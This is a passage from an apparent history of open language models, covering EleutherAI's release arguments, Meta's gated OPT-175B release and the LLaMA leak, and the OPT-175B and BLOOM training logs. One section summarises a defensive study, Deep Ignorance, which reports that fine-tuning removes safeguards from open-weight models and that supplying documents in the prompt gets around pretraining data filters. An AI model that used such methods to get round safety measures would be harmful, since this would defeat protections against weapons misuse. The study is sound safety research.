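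The claim that GPT-NeoX-20B contributed little to AI development is more plausible for the leading laboratories than for those behind them. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, trained its commercial model Jurassic-1 on the Pile, as its developers privately confirmed to Black and colleagues. Jurassic-1 was larger than GPT-NeoX-20B. The company benefited from EleutherAI's dataset, not its weights, but both came from the same project. By 2023 EleutherAI was advertising such benefits. Biderman called open-source researchers the "core innovation engine" of AI and asked the government to fund them so that the United States could keep its lead. If she was right, open research speeds up AI development in general, and the claim that GPT-NeoX-20B contributed little has to be defended by pointing to that model's modest abilities.

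Some people in the alignment community also complained that EleutherAI had advertised scaling and drawn more people into it. Leahy replied in 2022 that the staff of OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind had understood the importance of GPT-3 very quickly and did not need EleutherAI to point it out. He also thought the group had made alignment respectable among ordinary machine learning researchers. Of five core members who changed jobs because of EleutherAI, he said, four went into alignment. But these five were organisers, and their careers are weak evidence of what the thousands of others who had joined the chat server went on to do.

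Black and colleagues also accused opponents of release of inconsistency, because these opponents were happy to use large language models themselves and objected only to other people having them. A company could answer that it can watch its own use of a model but cannot watch strangers who have downloaded it. The accusation reflected a worry about concentrated power. The team considered companies and governments far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with a language model. On that view, a policy that leaves models only with companies and governments gives access to the groups more likely to do such harm.

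### Limits, precedent and irreversible release

EleutherAI never promised to release everything. In his 2021 post, Leahy wrote that EleutherAI would withhold a model with a quadrillion parameters, about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what it might do. Black and colleagues wrote that their case for release "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release" and urged other developers to consider what they released, how and when. Leahy also said the group had kept at least two discoveries secret for a time, including chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model solves harder problems by writing out intermediate steps.

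In practice, the group released models weaker than ones others already had. It never said at what size, between GPT-3's and a quadrillion parameters, it would stop releasing models.

Critics worried that EleutherAI's releases would set a bad example. The same objection had once persuaded Leahy. In 2019 he trained his own copy of GPT-2 and planned to publish it, until people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organisation in California, convinced him that this would set a bad precedent. He explained in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, that the copy was not dangerous, but that researchers would need a habit of holding back by the time somebody built a model that was. Such a habit is hard to establish. Shevlane, in an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, describes open sharing as routine and expected in the field.

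In 2022 Leahy still wanted researchers to accept that they should keep some systems to themselves. He told the Open Source Initiative that several groups loosely associated with EleutherAI believed in releasing everything, and that he strongly disagreed with them. The existence of these groups suggests that outsiders adopted EleutherAI's practice of releasing models more readily than its reservations about doing so. The extent of EleutherAI's influence on later developers is hard to establish. The timeline of important open models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) starts with Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and consists mainly of models from companies with their own commercial reasons to publish.

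A policy of staying behind the leaders also permits stronger releases as the leaders advance. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open models now trail closed ones by about four months. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites warnings from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that their newest models could already help people develop weapons such as biological ones, or might soon be able to. A model four months behind such systems could be dangerous too. The 2021 argument depended on GPT-3 being harmless as well as already existing, and staying behind the leaders guarantees only that a comparable model already exists.

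Nobody can recall a published model. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with a passage from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which states that there is no way to roll back all existing copies. Leahy does not discuss this in his 2021 post, but his other premises imply an answer, since recalling a model would achieve little if every serious wrongdoer could train another. Those premises do not cover harmful uses that nobody has foreseen, which he admitted were possible. OpenAI could block such a use once it noticed, whereas EleutherAI could only have published a warning.

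### How Leahy's and EleutherAI's positions developed

Leahy left to run Conjecture, an alignment company he co-founded in 2022. It kept its research secret unless it had a reason to publish. He insisted that his principles had not changed, since EleutherAI had always decided case by case, and said that a default of secrecy forced people to think before publishing. That year he also acknowledged that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake, though he did not believe it was, and pointed to interpretability research that had used the model.

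He later put more emphasis on the danger. On the podcast Clearer Thinking in June 2023, he warned that companies were building powerful AI systems into everyday infrastructure while others were running open-source systems on hobbyists' hardware around the world, so that "there will be no shut-off button". This is compatible with his 2021 post if he had stronger systems than GPT-J in mind, but in that post he had set out to help the same people, hobbyists with their own copies. According to ControlAI's profile page on him, he is now its US executive director and works on policies against the threat from superintelligent AI.

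Stella Biderman, a lead author of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, became EleutherAI's executive director. Her 2023 Senate statement focused on checking the systems already on sale and said little about future AI takeovers. She wrote in one heading that closed models "are not safe", because "their dangers are just hidden". She argued that the safety filters on commercial models were better at making them look safe than at making them safe. By contrast, anyone could search the training text of EleutherAI's models to check whether it contained their own writing, or whether a model had invented an answer or copied it.

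The point about training text is strong, and it applies to few other models because most developers who publish weights keep the text private. The point about filters helps her case less. If users can get around a filter on a company's server, they can also remove the safeguards from a model on their own computer, where no company can suspend their accounts.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

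By 2025 EleutherAI was working on a weakness of open models, which is that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards by training the model further. Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, by teaching the model to refuse certain requests or by suppressing what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues, a team from EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute that included Biderman, report that other researchers had consistently undone such safeguards within several hundred training steps. The team instead tried to stop the model from learning the dangerous material.

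Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a list. The team used a language model to help draw up this list from about 24,000 documents relevant to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of the terms go straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then processes the rest and discards those it classifies as dangerous. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every document that the word search flags, about 8% of the main training text. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

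The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. By the usual formula, each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train, more than GPT-J and less than GPT-NeoX-20B. The team tested the models on harmless biology questions related to dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test that never presents the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge did not suffer.

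The team then attacked its own models by training them on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards. The comparison included circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

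O'Brien and colleagues also found ways around the filter. When they put a relevant scientific abstract into the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer the questions. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text. The team notes that such an attacker may gain little, since someone who can find the right document could also read it. Each training attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so a well-funded group could run far larger attacks than the team tested. A developer also has to filter the text before training starts, so filtering can't change the unfiltered models that people have already downloaded.

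## Who could use Meta's OPT-175B, and why was access limited?

On 3 May 2022, Meta announced OPT-175B and offered it only to researchers it approved. The model was the largest in the Open Pre-trained Transformers family, which Meta had trained to roughly match GPT-3 in size and performance. It was almost nine times as large as GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI had made available to anyone three months earlier.

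### What Meta released

Anyone could download the smaller OPT models. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) lists seven, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and says that one with 66 billion would follow "soon". Meta also published its training code, metaseq, and a logbook of the OPT-175B training run.

The Decoder's *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* (2022) dates the release of the 66-billion-parameter model to 23 May, but the first entry in the model's file history on Hugging Face, Meta's *opt-66b* (2022), is from 23 June. The June date is safer because Hugging Face's software recorded it automatically, while The Decoder may have mistyped the month.

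### What the licence allowed

Meta put all its pretrained OPT models under one licence, which did not allow companies to build products on them, though they could download the smaller models. The Decoder also reported that people could use the 66-billion-parameter model "without restrictions", but this was true only of downloading it.

The full text, available in ScanCode LicenseDB's *OPT-175B License 2022*, permits only non-commercial research. It specifically bans:

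- commercial or production use
- military purposes and work "in the service of nuclear technology"
- surveillance, including research on surveillance
- biometric processing, such as face recognition
- any use that violates other people's rights or the law, including access from countries under a US embargo.

The same bans covered text the model generated. Meta could end the licence at any time by giving notice, even if the user had kept to the terms, and users had to cover Meta's losses from any legal claim over what they did with the model. The licence did not specifically ban disinformation or spam, the misuse that had worried OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2.

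Meta decided who received OPT-175B directly from the company, but its licence did not clearly forbid approved researchers from passing the files on. The licence let them distribute copies for non-commercial research if they attached the licence, although they could not transfer or sublicense their own rights.

### How Meta chose among applicants

Meta accepted applications from academics, industrial research laboratories, and people working in government and civil society. A company's researchers could therefore study OPT-175B even though the company could not sell anything based on it.

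In an update on 26 July, Meta (2022) said it gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, wrote from an academic or industry laboratory email address, and described their planned research in detail. Its staff checked each form by hand before sending a download link. The first two criteria relate to an applicant's standing and reveal little about what the person would do with the model. Independent researchers without publications could apply but had lower priority, as many of EleutherAI's volunteers would have.

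By the date of the update, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had applied, and Meta had approved 668 "entities" in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories. The approval rate cannot be calculated from these figures, because several applicants from one university may count as a single entity. Meta did not report how long applicants waited, how many it had refused, or what kinds of organisation made up the remaining 290 or so.

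### Meta's reasons

In *OPT*, the paper that introduced the models, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) say the non-commercial licence was meant to get researchers to measure the limits of large language models before companies deployed them more widely. They also argue that the whole research community should define risk, harm, bias and toxicity, and that it can do so only if it has models to study. Sharing the weights would also spare other groups the financial cost and carbon emissions of training their own copy.

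Saving money and involving more people would have been reasons to let anyone download the model. Delaying commercial use was a reason to restrict it, but the licence already forbade such use. Meta gave less explanation for screening applicants. Its announcement mentions preventing misuse, and its July update describes a gradual rollout during which researchers could help define the model's risks. Neither identifies the misuse Meta feared or explains why it would let anyone download a 66-billion-parameter model but not OPT-175B.

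IET's *Meta opens access to its massive AI language model* quotes Joelle Pineau, managing director of Meta AI, as saying that letting others examine one's work is "an important part of research". Journalists also saw commercial advantages for Meta. *GPT-Free*, in the newsletter The Batch, suggested that the release would attract engineers, improve the company's reputation after years of criticism over hatred and disinformation, and embarrass OpenAI. The Decoder pointed out that Meta wanted language models for moderating its own platforms and would benefit from outside research on their faults.

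### Tests of bias and toxicity

Meta's own tests gave the company reason for caution. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a sentence expressing a stereotype than to a paired sentence that doesn't. A model with no preference would score 50. OPT-175B scored 69.5 and GPT-3 scored 67.2. OPT-175B did worse than GPT-3 in seven of the nine categories, including race and gender, but better on religion and the same on disability.

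Results on the other tests were mixed. The hate speech scores in the table are F1 scores, which combine the share of hateful statements a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Test | Better score | OPT-175B | GPT-3 (DaVinci) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all categories | Lower | 69.5 | 67.2 |
| StereoSet, preference for stereotypes | Lower | 59.9 | 60.8 |
| StereoSet, combined with language ability | Higher | 60.0 | 60.8 |
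| Recognising hate speech, no demonstrations | Higher | 0.667 | 0.628 |
| Recognising hate speech, several demonstrations, three possible answers | Higher | 0.812 | 0.672 |

OPT-175B and GPT-3 scored nearly the same on StereoSet, which also measures stereotyping, so the evidence that OPT-175B was more biased is thin. The evidence on toxicity is clearer. For the RealToxicityPrompts test, Zhang and colleagues generated 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 prompts and estimated how likely each continuation was to be toxic. OPT-175B had a higher toxicity rate than GPT-3 or PaLM, a larger model from Google. All three produced more toxic text when the prompt was more toxic.

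Zhang and colleagues suspected the training text, which included a large collection of unmoderated Reddit conversations. Exposure to abuse could make a model both more likely to produce it and better at recognising it, which would fit the hate speech scores. But they had tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's API and noted that OpenAI might have added safety controls that the original model lacked. They raised this about hate speech, but it applies equally to toxicity, so part of the difference may come from those controls.

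Meta applied none of the existing methods for reducing toxic output to OPT-175B because its main goal was to replicate GPT-3. This made the comparison with GPT-3 cleaner, but everyone who received the model got it without those safeguards. One of Meta's dialogue tests suggests how much such methods could have helped. On prompts that the test's designers classed as unsafe, OPT-175B scored 0.567 for unsafe replies, compared with 0.250 for BlenderBot 1, an earlier Meta chatbot fine-tuned on selected conversations.

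These results are a good argument for keeping OPT-175B out of products, and Zhang and colleagues called the technology "premature for commercial deployment". The results are a weaker argument for screening researchers, because the tests measured what an ordinary user might see, not how much the model would help a spammer or propagandist. GPT-3 had similar faults, and OpenAI was already selling access to it.

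### What the gate kept out

Many researchers whom Meta would have approved lacked the hardware to run OPT-175B. *GPT-Free* reports that Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for AI said he would love to use the model, but that "few research labs actually have the infrastructure to run this model". Meta's code needed 16 Nvidia V100 processors. A laboratory using the cheaper 16-gigabyte version needed 22, according to Alpa's *Free, Unlimited OPT-175B Text Generation*.

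Alpa, a project that makes software for running large models, also put OPT-175B on a public website. Anyone could generate text there for free, and the page warned that the service had no safety measures. In September 2022 a second service, from the makers of the Colossal-AI software, offered the same "without any registration whatsoever", as Synced (2022) reported. Meta restricted access to the weights of OPT-175B, but the public could use the model through these websites, which Meta did not run. Alpa invited amateurs to play with the model, which is hard to reconcile with a research-only licence.

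Critics also questioned Meta's claim to be "democratizing access". *Don't expect large language models like the next GPT to be democratized*, an article from the technology site TNW, argued that openness does not make large models available to everyone, since a model like OPT-175B still cost several million dollars to train. An IEEE Spectrum article, reprinted by BINUS University as *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI* (2022), reported doubts that many researchers would benefit. Sameer Singh, who works on language models at the University of California, Irvine, wanted Meta to allow commercial use of at least the smaller models. He also thought the logbook might be more useful to researchers than OPT-175B itself, according to UC Irvine's *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI*.

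The word "open" also obscured the difference between the models that anyone could download and the one for which Meta screened applicants. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "open-weight" for most public models and keeps "fully open" for those whose weights, data and code come without limits on use. Even the smallest OPT model is not fully open by this definition, because its licence restricts use.

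### The LLaMA leak

Meta used the same scheme for LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters that it announced in February 2023. It invited the same groups to apply and judged each application separately. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* reuses clauses from the OPT licence. Computing's article *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests. The link led to a torrent, which users download from one another's computers, so there was no single server for Meta to shut down.

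Meta did not deny the leak. It defended its approach as a balance between responsibility and openness, and told Vice that it had shared LLaMA in the same way as its earlier language models (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). It also asked GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove a copy, but the link had already spread widely.

Vice called the LLaMA leak the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model, which implies that OPT-175B had gone ten months without one. OPT-175B was less tempting because few people could run a model with 350 gigabytes of weights. The smallest LLaMA model takes up 14 gigabytes, and 4chan users soon claimed to be running LLaMA at home. *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* (CyberScoop) reported that LLaMA also performed as well as or better than GPT-3 on standard tests. Meta (2023) later counted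 more than 100,000 requests for LLaMA, and a leak becomes more likely as more people receive the files and more others want them. Better screening is unlikely to explain why OPT-175B didn't leak, since the two schemes were so similar.

LLaMA also showed that parameter count is a poor basis for deciding which models to gate. In 2022 Meta had let anyone download a 66-billion-parameter OPT model. The largest LLaMA model was slightly smaller, but Meta had trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with about 180 billion in the whole OPT training collection.

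Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. Unlike fraudsters, law-abiding companies and amateurs had reason to avoid an unauthorised copy.

In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their letter, published by Hawley's office in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they acknowledged that open models help outsiders find and fix flaws. But they called LLaMA's protections "seemingly minimal" and argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own machines.

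A month later Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for both research and commercial use. It argued that wide access made models safer because thousands of developers could test them and fix problems. Fourteen months earlier it had wanted researchers to study the limits of such models before any wider commercial use. The two positions are easier to reconcile because Meta had trained the chat versions of Llama 2 to behave more safely and had paid outsiders to attack them, neither of which it did for OPT-175B.

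### Gated weights in 2025 and 2026

Gated access is still used, mainly for research models and specialised scientific ones. Any developer on Hugging Face can turn it on. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that the site automatically approves applicants once they share their personal details, unless the developer chooses to review requests by hand. Developers can later withdraw a user's access, which blocks further downloads but does not delete the user's copy.

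Meta still uses such forms. In 2025 it released Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter research model that writes and analyses computer code. The form on Meta's *Code World Model (CWM)* page asks for the applicant's name, date of birth, country, affiliation and job title, with "Reporter" and "Other" among the job titles listed. According to a copy of the project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, requests took up to an hour, which leaves little time for the kind of checks Meta described in 2022. Before releasing the model, Meta tested it for catastrophic risks and concluded that it added no significant danger to that from existing open models, so it did not rely on the form for safety.

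Meta's *Code World Model License* (2025) keeps the OPT licence's limit to non-commercial research and its bans on military and nuclear uses. It adds explicit bans on fraud, disinformation, spam and malware. It replaces the general bans on surveillance and biometric processing with narrower rules on espionage and on collecting sensitive personal information without consent. Meta can now end the licence only if the user breaks it.

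Meta still refuses some applicants. In 2026, an applicant denied access to SAM 3, Meta's model for outlining objects in images, complained in *Request for Manual Review of SAM 3 Access Application* that the company had given no reason. Another, who gave an affiliation with China's Harbin Institute of Technology and wanted the model for academic robotics research, posted *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*. US restrictions on exports to that university may explain the refusal, but the post does not mention them.

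Google screens applicants for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Google's request form, *AlphaFold 3*, limits the weights to non-commercial use and leaves approval to Google's "sole discretion". Google aims to answer within two to three business days, and Boston University tells its researchers to expect an answer within a few hours to a few days. Google also closes the gap in the OPT licence by allowing people to use the weights only if they received them directly from Google.

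Others favour gated access for the most capable general models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that when a model exceeds a defined danger threshold but has clear scientific value, developers let only researchers with verified credentials download it. It argues that licences alone are unlikely to be enough, citing allegations that military users ignored the ban in Meta's terms. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) opposes openly releasing the weights of such models, because the developer loses control of every copy. Gated downloads carry the same risk, as the LLaMA leak showed. *Beyond the Binary* also suggests sandboxes, which are controlled environments for studying a model. These can prevent researchers from obtaining the weights, but they let the developer decide which experiments researchers can run.

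## What do the training logs of OPT-175B and BLOOM show?

Meta screened applicants for OPT-175B's weights but made public the 114-page logbook its engineers kept during training. BigScience also published a running record, called a chronicle, of training the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM in 2022. The models were almost the same size, and both groups used Nvidia A100 GPUs. Meta's engineers restarted their run repeatedly over two months, while BigScience's engineers had few serious problems in three and a half months.

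### Why papers leave out the daily record

Research papers usually describe the settings that worked and the finished model's scores. Authors seldom have reason to include breakdowns and abandoned fixes, because these are not research findings. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* says that people often discuss the withholding of models, but rarely the "hidden knowledge" needed to train them. Zhang and colleagues summarise OPT-175B's training problems in a few paragraphs and refer readers to the logbook for the exact settings.

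Meta said it published the logbook to help other researchers build on its work, and to disclose how much computing and staff time the model had needed. It cited publication guidelines from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and guidance from NIST, the US standards agency.

Outsiders could follow BLOOM's training as it happened. BigScience posted progress on Twitter and put its charts online. According to the project's working notes, *tr11 176B ML*, a program copied the detailed logs to a public page every hour. The notes also give the reasoning behind many settings, including how often to save checkpoints. The team had planned to save one every 250 steps, until it lost several hours of work in a crash. Someone then calculated that 250 steps would take about eight hours at full batch size, so a badly timed crash could waste nearly all of that. The team eventually saved every 100 steps, or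 about every three hours.

### Hardware failures

The GPUs training a model exchange results at every step, so one broken GPU can stop the whole run. Engineers then have to find the faulty machine, replace it and resume from the last checkpoint.

Zhang and colleagues report that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts of OPT-175B. Each time, the engineers paused training, ran diagnostic tests and took the suspect machines out of use. They removed more than 100 machines over the two months. They subtracted the manual restarts from the machines removed to estimate that the software had also restarted the run automatically at least 70 times. The estimate is rough because it assumes that each restart removed about one machine. If it is right, the run restarted about every 14 hours, counting both manual and automatic restarts.

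BLOOM's hardware was more reliable. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report one or two GPU failures a week. OPT-175B had about 12 restarts a week, roughly six to twelve times as many, on 2.6 times as many GPUs. GPU failures and restarts are slightly different measures, but Meta's larger cluster probably explains only part of the gap.

BigScience also kept four spare eight-GPU machines ready to take over. Checkpoints were three hours apart, so a crash erased an hour and a half of training on average. Software problems did more damage, stopping the run several times for five to ten hours when a bug froze the data-loading program or disks filled up. stas00's *[valid] deadlock workaround* (2022) describes one freeze in May, which happened while the program was testing the model on held-out text. The team had seen the same freeze before, but this time a tracing tool had recorded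 what each process was doing, so a colleague could find the cause.

### How OPT-175B's training diverged

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It normally falls fast at first and then slowly for weeks, but sometimes it jumps. If the loss soon comes back down, engineers call the jump a spike. If it keeps rising or never recovers, training has diverged, and continuing wastes computing time.

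Divergence can start when a change to the weights is too large. At each step the software calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. It then changes the weights by an amount that depends on the gradient and the learning rate. The gradient is reliable only for small changes, so a large change can make the model worse, which may produce an even larger gradient at the next step.

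Zhang and colleagues noticed two other warning signs when the loss diverged:

- The numbers coming out of the model's last layer, its activations, grew sharply.
- The loss scale fell to zero. OPT-175B's weights were in a 16-bit number format that rounds very small values to zero. To preserve small gradients, the software multiplies the loss by a scale factor and later divides the factor out again. When a result is too large for the format, the software lowers the factor. A factor near zero therefore means that results kept overflowing however far the software scaled them down.

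The engineers used these signs to decide how far to rewind. They looked for an earlier checkpoint where the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank again. They restarted from there with a lower learning rate, which made every later correction smaller. The run then recovered, and the changes in learning rate are visible in the model's error on held-out text.

Early in training they also tightened gradient clipping, which limits the overall size of the gradient. If the gradient's length (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) exceeds a threshold *c*, the software shrinks the whole list:

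clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, c ÷ length)

Meta lowered the clipping threshold *c* from 1.0 to 0.3. The software would previously have halved a gradient of length 2, but now it reduced it to 15% of its original length.

The team also tried replacing AdamW, a method that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, with the simpler stochastic gradient descent, but the model soon stopped improving and they switched back. Resetting the loss scale helped the run recover from some divergences but not others. Updating Megatron, Nvidia's code for training large models, helped more because it slowed the growth of the activations and made training faster.

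The engineers changed several things under pressure during a single run, and nobody trained a second OPT-175B without those changes. The log is therefore better evidence that the changes worked as a whole than that any one of them did.

The planned learning rate for OPT-175B may have been part of the problem. The planned peak was 0.00012, compared with 0.00008 for the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, even though the rate never rises with size among the smaller OPT models. BLOOM's peak was 0.00006, half of OPT-175B's. The training text can matter too. Zhang and colleagues left out parts of the Pile, some because they had caused jumps in the gradient in tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

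### How long should training have taken?

The published figures allow a simple estimate of the time lost. Meta planned to train OPT-175B on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3. Each of the 992 GPUs performed up to 147 trillion operations a second (147 TFLOP/s).

- Total work: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 operations
- Combined speed: 992 × 147 trillion = 1.46 × 10^17 operations a second
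- Time: 3.15 × 10^23 ÷ 1.46 × 10^17 = 2.16 million seconds, or 25 days

The true minimum is probably closer to 33 days. To save memory, developers often discard the intermediate results of each prediction and recalculate them when working out the corrections. This adds about two operations per parameter for each token, which raises the 6 in the formula to 8 and the total to 4.2 × 10^23 operations. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether their speed figure includes the repeated work, but Meta's total for the run, 4.3 × 10^23, suggests that it does.

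Training actually lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, or 63 days. About half of that time was therefore not uninterrupted training at top speed. Stoppages, tests and repeating steps after a rewind took up some of it. The GPUs may also have run below 147 TFLOP/s for long periods.

According to BigScience's notes, BLOOM's training began on 11 March 2022, and the model had processed 325 billion tokens by 28 June. At full batch size, one step covered 4.2 million tokens and took about 105 seconds. At that pace, 325 billion tokens would take 94 days, but BigScience needed 109. Part of the difference arose because the team began with smaller batches, which used the GPUs at about half their later speed.

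| | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | November 2021 to January 2022 | March to July 2022 |
| GPUs in use | 992 | 384 |
| 16-bit number format | float16 | bfloat16 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00012 | 0.00006 |
| Hardware trouble | At least 35 manual and an estimated 70 or more automatic restarts | One or two GPU failures a week |
| Behaviour of the loss | Repeated divergence | One spike, with a quick recovery |
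| Estimated training time at full speed | About 33 of 63 days | About 94 of the first 109 days |

BLOOM took longer to train than OPT-175B because it had fewer GPUs, but BigScience wasted much less GPU time. The price of such runs depends on the GPU hours used (see the later comparison of replication costs).

### Why the number format mattered

Before BLOOM, BigScience spent several months on a 104-billion-parameter trial that kept diverging, which Hugging Face calls "a complete failure". That trial ran on Nvidia's older V100 GPUs in float16, the format Meta also used. For BLOOM, the team had A100s, which support another 16-bit format, bfloat16.

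Both formats use one bit for the sign and split the other 15 between an exponent, which sets the range, and a fraction, which sets the precision. Float16 has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. Its largest number is 65,504, so 250 × 250 = 62,500 fits but 256 × 256 = 65,536 overflows. Bfloat16 has eight exponent bits, as many as the usual 32-bit format, and can hold numbers above 10^38, so overflow is very unlikely.

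In exchange, bfloat16 is less precise. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are about 0.008 apart in bfloat16 and about 0.001 apart in float16. Hugging Face argues that training tolerates this because it takes many small, imperfect steps, and later steps correct earlier errors. BigScience also kept a 32-bit copy of the weights, applied updates to that copy and added up gradients in 32 bits. Otherwise, rounding could have erased many of the small updates.

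Le Scao and colleagues write that bfloat16 "proved to solve the instability problem". This gives the format too much credit, because BigScience had changed several other things since the trial:

- The random numbers with which training starts were much smaller. *tr11 176B ML* calls this "very crucial", since the trial could not get past its first few thousand steps until the team reduced them. ML Engineering's *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, part of an online guide by Stas Bekman, who worked on BLOOM, also doubts that any single change explains the smooth run.
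- The model had a more ordinary shape. According to the trial's notes, *tr8 104B wide*, the list of numbers representing each token was 512 times as long as the number of layers, when 150 to 200 times was normal. For BLOOM the ratio was about 205.
- BLOOM had an extra normalisation step right after the first layer, which turns tokens into numbers. The team had found that this step steadied training but made the model somewhat worse at tasks without demonstrations. It kept the step as a precaution, and Le Scao and colleagues later suggested that bfloat16 might have made it unnecessary.

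Experiments on newer number formats support the general point that range and precision affect stability. The Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* reports that training language models with 8-bit numbers eventually became unstable with every combination of formats, especially for larger models trained for longer, while a comparison run in bfloat16 remained stable.

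Meta's A100s also supported bfloat16, but the software was barely ready. Microsoft's Olatunji Ruwase wrote the bfloat16 code for BLOOM in January 2022, the month OPT-175B finished training, and BigScience needed a pre-release version of PyTorch to run it.

### What readers could and could not learn

Meta's logbook appeared in May 2022, when BLOOM had been training for almost two months, so it cannot explain why BLOOM's run was calmer. BigScience had learned about float16 from its own trial and from engineers at Microsoft and Nvidia, who had trained a 530-billion-parameter model and advised it directly. Groups without such contacts had to rely on what others published. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) calls logbooks "one of the best sources" on handling instability and choosing settings.

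According to BLOOM's records, the two months before training began were the hardest. Some faults appeared only when the team used all 48 machines. During training, one person usually watched the run. Staff in Europe and on Canada's west coast covered most of the day between them, so nobody had to carry a pager. The supercomputer's scheduling system let only the person who had started a job stop it, which was a problem when that person was asleep. The team therefore made the training program check regularly for a certain file and shut down if the file existed, so any colleague could stop the run by creating it.

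The logs were less useful for explaining why a loss jumped. During an earlier BigScience trial with 13 billion parameters, the loss leapt from about 3 to about 9 and took some 500 steps to recover. The engineers discussed the cause but reached no definite answer. Finding the cause often requires the exact text the model was being trained on at that moment. According to *LLM Tech Report Notes* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI later examined the batches of text at which spikes occurred in training its model OLMo 2, and found many passages with long repetitions. Readers of Meta's logbook could not make the same check on OPT-175B, because Meta had not released the assembled training text.

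### Later training records

Few developers followed the example at first. The list in *Resources*, last updated in February 2024, has six entries. Four cover BLOOM, its failed predecessor, OPT-175B and Tsinghua's GLM-130B. The other two date from 2023 and cover IDEFICS, Hugging Face's model for text and images, and BloombergGPT, whose developers put their account in a section of the paper.

The closest later equivalent to BLOOM's live charts was a public dashboard that the company Prime Intellect ran while it trained its model INTELLECT-1 on computers in several places. The company afterwards published checkpoints and training data. The Allen Institute releases the data, logs and checkpoints of its OLMo models, and its researchers discussed their failed runs in an interview with the newsletter Interconnects.

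Other groups publish accounts written after training. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* covers breakdowns, small experiments whose results did not hold at full scale, and a run the team restarted after a trillion tokens. The slides *Trinity Large & torchtitan* (2026) describe an unreliable cluster and sudden jumps in the gradient during training of Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model. Such accounts are easier to read than a logbook, but the developers choose what to include, and readers cannot follow the decisions day by day.

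Meta has published summary figures for a much larger run, the training of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs. It counted 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Software handled about 99% of the recoveries. By Meta's estimates, engineers did about a third of OPT-175B's restarts by hand.

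## How was BLOOM built by a public research collaboration?

BLOOM's training took less than four months, but BigScience had started preparing for it more than a year earlier. Its volunteers chose most of the training text and debated who should control it. The French state provided the computing time, and Hugging Face, a private company, provided full-time staff.

### From a supercomputer grant to 1,200 registrations

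In late 2020, Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief scientific officer, began talks with the two French public bodies behind the Jean Zay supercomputer: GENCI, which designed and built it, and IDRIS, which runs it. As seven participants, including Wolf, recall in the case study *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the talks soon settled on a model with about 100 billion parameters. Jean Zay had close to 2,700 GPUs. Hugging Face and French language researchers applied for a public grant of computing time, naming openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's values.

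BigScience's organisers modelled the project on large collaborations in physics and genetics. They personally invited 200 to 300 people, then let anyone join. The project opened in May 2021 with 10 working groups and ended with 30, on subjects from model design and engineering to privacy, law and carbon emissions.

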